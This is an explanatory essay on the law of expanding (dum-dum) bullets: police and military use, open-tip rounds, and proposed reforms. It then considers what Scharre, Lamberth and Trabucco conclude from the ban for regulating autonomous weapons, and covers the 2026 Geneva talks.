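### Police bullets and the charge of cruelty

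Many police forces use expanding bullets, including those in New York, France and several Swiss cantons. They do so because these bullets are more likely to disable a suspect before the suspect can fire back, and less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. The Declaration and Rule 77 are rules of war, so neither applies to ordinary policing.

Critics have used this difference to make opposing arguments against the law. Civil society organisations object that governments fire bullets at their own citizens that they may not fire at enemy soldiers. The Defense Department argues that if police forces everywhere accept these bullets in peacetime, states cannot really think them needlessly cruel.

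*Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* answers both objections, starting with the physics. A bullet's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its velocity, and its capacity to wound depends largely on how much of that energy it transfers to the body. The expanding .303 left the barrel with about 3,136 joules, while a common 9 mm police bullet leaves with about 490. The original jacketed .303 transferred about 20 per cent of its energy, and the dum-dum about 80 per cent.

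On those figures, the jacketed rifle bullet of the 1890s transferred roughly 630 joules and the dum-dum about 2,500. A 9 mm hollow-point that stops inside the body can transfer at most 490 joules, less than the jacketed bullet that British soldiers complained was too weak. Energy is only a rough guide, because the organs a bullet hits and the depth at which it releases its energy also matter, but these factors are unlikely to offset a fivefold difference between the two expanding bullets.

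Survival rates support the same conclusion. Coupland and Loye estimate that about 12 per cent of people with a 500-joule abdominal wound die where surgery is available, and that over 50 per cent, perhaps nearer 90, die from a 3,000-joule one. In a separate study of Red Cross surgical records, Coupland found that mortality from abdominal wounds stayed below 20 per cent when the bullet transferred up to about 1,100 joules, then rose steeply to 60 per cent at 1,400 and 80 per cent at 1,500. Modern assault rifle bullets leave the barrel with more than 1,400 joules. Unlike a police pistol bullet, an expanding rifle bullet that stopped in the body at close range could transfer enough energy to put the wound in the range where mortality rises steeply.

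This argument fails when the police use rifles. In March 2000 a Swiss police sniper fired an expanding bullet from a military rifle, killing a man who had seriously wounded an officer and barricaded himself in his apartment. For such cases, the 2017 article bases the justification on the rules on when police may shoot. Under United Nations principles, officers may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A soldier may shoot an enemy combatant who threatens nobody at that moment, so long as the enemy has not surrendered or been disabled. Because the law permits soldiers to kill so much more widely, there is more reason to limit the injury each of their shots causes.

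Police use of expanding bullets undermines the claim that expansion is inherently cruel, but it does little to weaken the case against expanding rifle bullets on the battlefield. The American argument is strong for military pistols, because the bullet and the wound are the same as in police work and only the rules for opening fire differ.

### Hostage rescue and open tips

Soldiers sometimes do work that looks like policing. According to the US manual, American forces have used expanding bullets in counterterrorism and hostage rescue, including during armed conflicts. In *Old Laws, New Bullets*, a paper for the European armies' organisation Finabel, Trobec (2026) observes that some state practice and legal writing since the start of the century seem to allow an exception for such "police like" operations.

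The exception is easiest to defend when the hostage-takers have nothing to do with the war. A bank robber does not become a combatant by being near a front line, and the rules of law enforcement apply even if soldiers carry out the rescue. The exception is harder to defend when the hostage-takers belong to one of the warring sides. The 2017 article follows the legal scholar Nils Melzer in arguing that the choice of rules should depend on the operation's purpose. If the main aim is to free hostages and not to gain a military advantage, the rescuers should follow the rules of law enforcement. They may then use expanding bullets, but may kill only when necessary to save lives.

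That condition also keeps the exception narrow. A soldier patrolling occupied territory may have to fight insurgents and protect civilians from attack within the same hour. The army could hardly issue two kinds of rifle ammunition and expect the soldier to change magazines whenever the legal position changed. The 2017 article would therefore limit expanding bullets to planned operations to protect civilians in imminent danger. The American manual treats the bullets as lawful in ordinary combat too, so this problem does not arise under it.

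Open-tip bullets raise a different problem because they look like hollow-points but are not designed to expand. Manufacturers form the jacket from the base forward, which makes the bullet more accurate and leaves a small opening at the nose. One such bullet, the MatchKing, dominated competitive rifle shooting in the United States. In September 1980 the US Army Marksmanship Unit asked the army's lawyers whether it could use the MatchKing even in competitions. Military lawyers eventually accepted open-tip ammunition for combat, reasoning that the opening is a by-product of manufacture and does not make the bullet expand easily. Small Arms Defense Journal reports that in 2010 US Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps adopted an open-tip 5.56 mm round, the MK318, for all their weapons of that calibre. One other government also reviewed the round favourably.

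The 1899 Declaration bans bullets that expand or flatten easily, and one of its two examples is a bullet whose jacket "does not entirely cover the core". A bullet with a hole in the nose of its jacket fits that example even if it does not expand easily. In these reviews, the lawyers gave priority to the general phrase, which is sensible because the examples are there to illustrate it. But this reading makes the ban harder to police, because telling an open-tip bullet from a hollow-point may require a firing test.

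### Two proposals for a different rule

Berry, an American military lawyer, argued in 2010 that states should reconsider the whole ban. Just Security presents the same case. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan reported that the standard M855 rifle bullet often passed through an enemy at close range without stopping him. They then fired more rounds, and ricochets and bullets that went through bodies or walls endangered civilians. Berry's strongest example is a suicide bomber, whom soldiers must stop instantly to save everyone nearby. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires armies to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when choosing their weapons, and an expanding bullet might satisfy that duty better than a jacketed one.

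Only the concern for bystanders is new in this argument; Ardagh made the rest of it in 1899. The 2017 article replies that the law of war does not let an army protect civilians by inflicting worse injuries on combatants. The International Court of Justice has called both the protection of civilians and the ban on unnecessary suffering "cardinal" principles and has not ranked them. The reply is weak in the case of a suicide bomber, because an injury needed to stop an explosion is not unnecessary. It is more persuasive against issuing expanding bullets to all troops, because most of the people hit would be ordinary soldiers. The evidence that jacketed bullets fail still consists largely of soldiers' reports, as it did on the Indian frontier.

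Practice can narrow an old weapons ban. Trobec describes how armies adopted explosive projectiles lighter than the 400-gram limit of 1868 for use against aircraft and vehicles. Few governments protested, and lawyers now generally read the 1868 ban as covering only bullets meant to explode in a person. Those projectiles let armies destroy machines that did not exist in 1868. Hollow-point rifle bullets offer a smaller gain, which may be why the 1899 ban has not narrowed in a comparable way.

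Switzerland, whose delegate had first raised the dum-dum at The Hague, proposed a stricter rule in the 1990s at the first review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The draft judged bullets by their effects. It would have banned any bullet that, when fired from 25 metres or more, transferred over 20 joules per centimetre to human tissue in the first 15 centimetres of its path.

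If the limit is an average of 20 joules per centimetre, a lawful bullet could release at most 300 joules over 15 centimetres. A jacketed rifle bullet that stayed point-first for that distance would probably pass, and one that tumbled early would fail, though the 1899 text permits both. A dum-dum that released 2,500 joules evenly over 30 centimetres would average about 83 per centimetre, four times the limit. A 9 mm hollow-point with 490 joules would average just under 20 if it stopped in 25 centimetres, and about 33 if it stopped in 15. The formula would therefore have separated rifles from pistols quite well, but some police ammunition would have been close to the limit.

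The proposal addressed Crozier's complaint that a rule about construction regulates the wrong thing, and replaced his vague wording with a number. States never adopted it. It would have required an agreed laboratory test and might have outlawed rifle ammunition that armies already held in large quantities.

### One cartridge in four settings

Suppose that a soldier or police officer fires the same 9 mm hollow-point cartridge from the same pistol in four different situations.

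In a war fought only between parties to the Declaration, the treaty applies directly and forbids the bullet. Its text makes no exception for pistols or low energy. Even the United States accepts that the treaty binds its parties in such a war. A defender of the bullet could say that it violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, because the wound is far smaller than a dum-dum's. If the United States entered the war, the treaty would no longer bind any side. The Red Cross would then say that Rule 77 still forbade the bullet, and the United States would say that only the general ban on superfluous injury remained.

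The Declaration never applies to an internal conflict between a government and rebels. The Red Cross holds that Rule 77 forbids a soldier to fire the cartridge at a rebel fighter, and the United States again denies that such a rule exists. The International Criminal Court could try the soldier only where the Kampala amendment applied, and the prosecutor would have to prove the mental element, which would be very difficult with a pistol bullet that many police forces issue.

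If soldiers use the cartridge to rescue hostages during the same conflict, its legality depends on the purpose of the raid and on who is holding the hostages. If the captors are ordinary criminals, the rules of law enforcement apply and permit the bullet. If they are rebel fighters, Melzer's approach also permits it, provided that the soldiers kill only to save lives. A lawyer who regards any attack on rebel fighters as combat would apply Rule 77 and forbid the bullet. American lawyers would permit it whether they considered the raid law enforcement or combat.

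When a police officer fires an expanding bullet during an arrest, the law of war does not apply, even if the country is at war elsewhere. The officer must meet the much stricter test for using lethal force, but no international rule forbids the bullet itself. Amnesty International criticised Swiss police over such ammunition in 2006. Campaigners more widely appeal to humanity and consistency, since the Declaration does not cover the police.

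## What does Paul Scharre conclude from the ban, and does it carry over to autonomous weapons?

Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, treats the bullet ban as evidence about autonomous weapons. His book on these weapons, *Army of None* (2018), includes a chapter on the history of arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and his colleague Megan Lamberth compare more than forty attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and consider what they imply for military uses of AI.

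### A successful but "strange" ban

Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if it restrains, even incompletely, how states develop, produce, deploy or use a weapon. They rank the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful, although the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme when it signed the biological weapons treaty, and Syria used gas after joining the chemical weapons ban.

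They argue that arms control works best when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which covers the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk that it destabilises a crisis. Military value counts most. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and can tell if others are complying, and how many states have to take part.

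The 1899 conference banned three new technologies: expanding bullets, projectiles that spread gas, and projectiles dropped from balloons. Scharre and Lamberth find that only expanding bullets stayed off the battlefield, and they call that ban largely successful. They also call it "strange" because expanding bullets are better at stopping people, police and hunters use them every day, and the extra injury has a purpose. They explain this by saying that weapons bans build on one another. Many states renounce these bullets because the 1899 ban exists, and that ban built on the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. Riot-control gas is similarly odd, since police may use it on a crowd but soldiers may not use it on an enemy.

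The evidence that expanding bullets work better comes from hunting, policing and self-defence, where the range is usually short. Infantry in 1914 expected to fight at longer range, where expansion added little. Expanding bullets were therefore less valuable to armies than Scharre and Lamberth suggest. This makes the ban easier to explain, but a weaker precedent for banning a weapon that armies badly want. Habit and precedent may still explain why the ban lasted into recent wars, in which soldiers fighting at close range complained about jacketed ammunition.

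Scharre and Lamberth also argue that fear of enemy reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. This claim fits poorly with Britain's decision to withhold the Mark V bullet from its troops in South Africa, since no treaty bound Britain and some Boers were firing soft-nosed rounds. Elsewhere they allow that a state's own sense of what is appropriate can hold it back, which better describes British policy towards the Boers. The difference affects how much checking a treaty needs, because a government that would hold back anyway can tolerate more doubt about its enemies than one that holds back only as long as they do.

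### What armies would give up

Armies would lose more from a ban on autonomous weapons than they did from giving up expanding bullets, which left them with their rifles, their tactics and nearly all of their firepower. Software that selects targets lets a drone finish its attack after the enemy has jammed its radio link. It also lets a defensive system fire faster than a person could decide to, and lets a few operators launch more weapons than they could steer. Remotely piloted weapons are the obvious substitute, but many of them fail when jamming cuts the link.

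Scharre and Lamberth suspect that some talk of AI as a "game-changing" military technology is hype. But a government that believes the hype will resist a ban as firmly as if it were true.

Gas is a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than the expanding bullet. In 1915 nobody knew how much gas could achieve, and the stalemate in the trenches made commanders willing to try it. By the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome. In the Second World War the major powers held large stocks of gas but hardly used them in battle. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this mainly to generals having learned that gas would bring retaliation in kind without changing the result.

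Britain already had combat experience with expanding bullets, and most other governments saw little need for them. Autonomous weapons are still more like poison gas in 1915, because armies do not yet know how much they would lose by giving them up.

Perceived horribleness, the other side of the scale, is also harder to establish for autonomous weapons. Surgeons could describe what an expanding bullet did to flesh and bone, and newspapers could print pictures of it. A person killed by a drone has the same injuries whether an operator or a computer chose the target. The objections to autonomous weapons concern the decision to kill. Software may mistake a civilian for a soldier, no one may be answerable for the error, and machines reacting to one another may escalate a crisis. These are serious harms, and Scharre and Lamberth's idea of horribleness can include them. But campaigners cannot show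 them in a photograph of a wound, and a government can always reply that better software will reduce the errors.

### What an enemy can inspect

Scharre and Lamberth cite the bullet ban, which has no formal verification system, as proof that arms control can work without one. States only need some way of seeing what their rivals are doing, and captured cartridges are enough for rifle ammunition.

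Investigators can learn much less from a captured drone than from a bullet. They can see its cameras and other sensors, but may not be able to see the program that interprets the signals. Even if engineers recover the program, they may find that the drone could attack either on an operator's command or on its own, and the wreck may not show which happened. Firing a bullet that expands easily always breaks the 1899 rule in a war the rule covers, but a drone that can select its own targets might remain under human control for a whole war.

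Software is also quicker to change than ammunition. General Gatacre needed thousands of men to file down bullets in the Sudan, and every altered round was physical evidence. A government could send new targeting software to thousands of drones in far less time, and replace it before inspectors arrived. Scharre and Lamberth therefore call inspections a weak solution unless engineers find a reliable way to detect such updates, perhaps by monitoring software continuously or building limits into the hardware.

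They consider three other approaches. States could restrict the chips that AI systems run on, though this would do little about drones that can recognise a target with a small onboard computer. They could regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to another vessel, but a software update could change that too. Or they could ban something visible instead of the software. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever their software can do.

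This last approach resembles the 1899 rule, which restricted how a bullet was built in order to control the wound it made. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile because it was too hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But a rule based on a visible feature also bans weapons that nobody objects to. In 1899 this made almost no difference to most armies, because they already used full metal jackets. A ban on all small armed drones, however, would include remotely piloted ones, which armies now use in huge numbers.

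### A line that armies can keep to

Scharre and Lamberth find that simple prohibitions last longer than rules that forbid a weapon in only some circumstances. "No AI" is not as clear a rule as "no gas", because AI is also used to sort images and predict when engines need repair. They therefore recommend narrow limits on particular uses of AI.

States disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, which makes "no autonomous weapons" a less clear rule than "no gas", and existing law complicates the definition further. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can "detect and engage a single target object". Australia wanted to keep one such weapon, an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. Under the treaty, a weapon's ability to find its own target is part of the case for allowing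 it, because a submunition that seeks out a tank is less likely to hit a civilian. Anyone drafting a ban on autonomous weapons would have to decide whether to keep that exemption.

Armed forces must also be able to follow the rule in combat. Manufacturers did most of what the bullet ban required, and a soldier issued jacketed ammunition only had to leave it unaltered. The submarine rules between the world wars were much harder to follow, because they required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to provide for the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to give the warning lost its main protection, and it had no room to take the crew aboard. Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rules on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but Germany began relaxing them within weeks.

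A requirement that a person approve every attack could fail in the same way. It is easy to meet while communications work. Once the enemy jams them, the commander has to choose between losing the drone and letting it attack without approval, and may face that choice again with every launch. A ban on building weapons that can attack without approval would remove the temptation but would be harder to verify.

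### How many states have to agree

Scharre and Lamberth expect arms control to be easier when only a few states matter, as in the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. They expect it to be difficult for AI because civilian companies develop the technology and many countries can obtain it.

The bullet ban is a partial exception to their rule. Any state with a cartridge factory could have made expanding bullets, and soldiers could improvise them with a file, yet the ban held among dozens of governments. Access to a weapon matters less when few armies want it, and only Britain had made expanding bullets its standard ammunition. Most of the pressure therefore fell on the British government, which had largely changed its mind before it joined the treaty. By contrast, several major powers want autonomous weapons, and each can point to the others as a reason not to stop.

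### Defining a ban by construction or by intent

Scharre and Lamberth advise states that want to ban a weapon before it exists to define it by its intended effect, because nobody can predict the technical details. Their model is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness but allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily. States adopted the ban at the same review conference where Switzerland proposed its energy limit for bullets.

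The gas declaration of 1899 shows what can go wrong with technical details. It covered only gas delivered by projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from 5,730 canisters that they had carried to the front and opened by hand, and Germany then argued that it had not broken the rule. (It had already fired gas shells in October 1914 and January 1915, to no effect.)

Britain already had the Mark IV in service, so for Britain the bullet ban was not pre-emptive. The delegates knew what the weapon looked like and could describe it by its exposed core or cut jacket. Under a rule based on intent, every government would clear its own weapons, as it would have under Captain Crozier's proposed test of needless cruelty. For example, a government could build a drone that picks its own targets and say it intended that function only as a backup, or only for use against vehicles.

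An intent-based rule would therefore age better but be harder to check, and checking is already the more difficult problem for autonomous weapons. The advice about pre-emptive bans is also becoming less relevant. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. Like the delegates in 1899, drafters may soon have to describe existing weapons that at least one army is unwilling to give up.

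An imperfect rule may still be worth making early. The 1868 declaration did not cover the dum-dum, but it gave the bullet's critics a principle to appeal to, and British ministers found it easier to show that the bullet was not explosive than that it respected the declaration's spirit. Rules on bombing from the air developed in a similar way, from the balloon declaration of 1899 to a detailed treaty on protecting civilians in 1977. But bombing destroyed whole cities during those 78 years, and a legal principle's eventual success may be little comfort to the people it fails to protect before then.

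### Would enforcement have made the difference?

Lena Trabucco, of the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, draws a very different lesson from the ban. In *Regulating New Weapons* (2025), an essay for the Hoover Institution, Trabucco calls it a precedent that is "fragile without enforcement". Many colonial powers claimed that it applied only to wars among European nations, and loopholes and weak enforcement undermined compliance. Trabucco concludes that rules for new weapons need credible verification and must apply in every kind of war. Trabucco's preferred model is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which an international organisation inspects members.

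The colonial record supports the demand for wider rules, but it provides little evidence about enforcement. Britain had not yet joined the Declaration when colonial forces used the Mark V against the Zulu in 1906, and the reciprocity clause would have exempted that war anyway. Inspectors at Woolwich would therefore have found no breach. In wars between parties to the Declaration, where the rule did apply, compliance was good without inspectors.

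This history also shows a gap in Scharre and Lamberth's verdict. Expanding bullets stayed out of wars between major powers, but they were used in other conflicts after 1899. A treaty on autonomous weapons with a similar reciprocity clause could be a success by their definition and still leave governments free to use the weapons against rebels, who could rarely use them in return.

Chemical weapons do not settle the argument in Trabucco's favour either. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of declared stockpiles, but inspections did not stop Syria from using gas. The bullet ban has had no inspectors, yet states have complied with it better in wars with each other, probably because they had less to gain by breaking it. The delegates of 1899 drew a similar distinction when they trusted states to keep a ban on expanding bullets in good faith, but not a ban on new rifles.

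Trabucco is therefore probably right that a ban on autonomous weapons would need strong verification, although the bullet ban is poor evidence for this. The Hoover Institution essay gives better reasons when it discusses AI itself: algorithms leave few physical traces, civilian programs can serve military purposes, and rival powers fear falling behind. Trabucco adds that bans usually collapse once a technology becomes central to military power. Scharre and Lamberth, who also give the most weight to military value, would largely agree.

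### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition might prevent states from agreeing on rules that day. An expert group adopted a text that month, but Løvold (2026) calls it "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder has criticised the delays.

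The treaty's review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, and by Løvold's account a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The talks ran past their last scheduled day into the early hours of 21 November. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three the draft contained neither.

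In the final text, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations. Løvold blames the United States as well, though the specific objections Løvold reports from the final night came from Russia.

ABC News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed less favorably. The new wording was only a small advance. According to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, the previous review conference had already instructed the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus" for ten days in 2022. The 2026 decision adds a target date and the aim of producing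 an instrument.

The bullet ban would have failed under the same consensus rule, because Britain and the United States objected to it. The Hague conference adopted it anyway, and Britain joined eight years later. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also avoid the need for consensus by leaving the convention's talks, as Løvold recommends. Opponents of anti-personnel mines did this after the same convention failed to ban them, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997.

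Scharre and Lamberth report that that treaty led to the destruction of more than 53 million mines and influenced American policy. But the United States, Russia and China never signed it, and Russian forces laid at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine in 2022. Britain accepted the ban on dum-dum bullets when it had little military reason left to resist. The United States and Russia still expect autonomous weapons to be very useful, so they would be less likely than Britain was to later join a treaty made without them.
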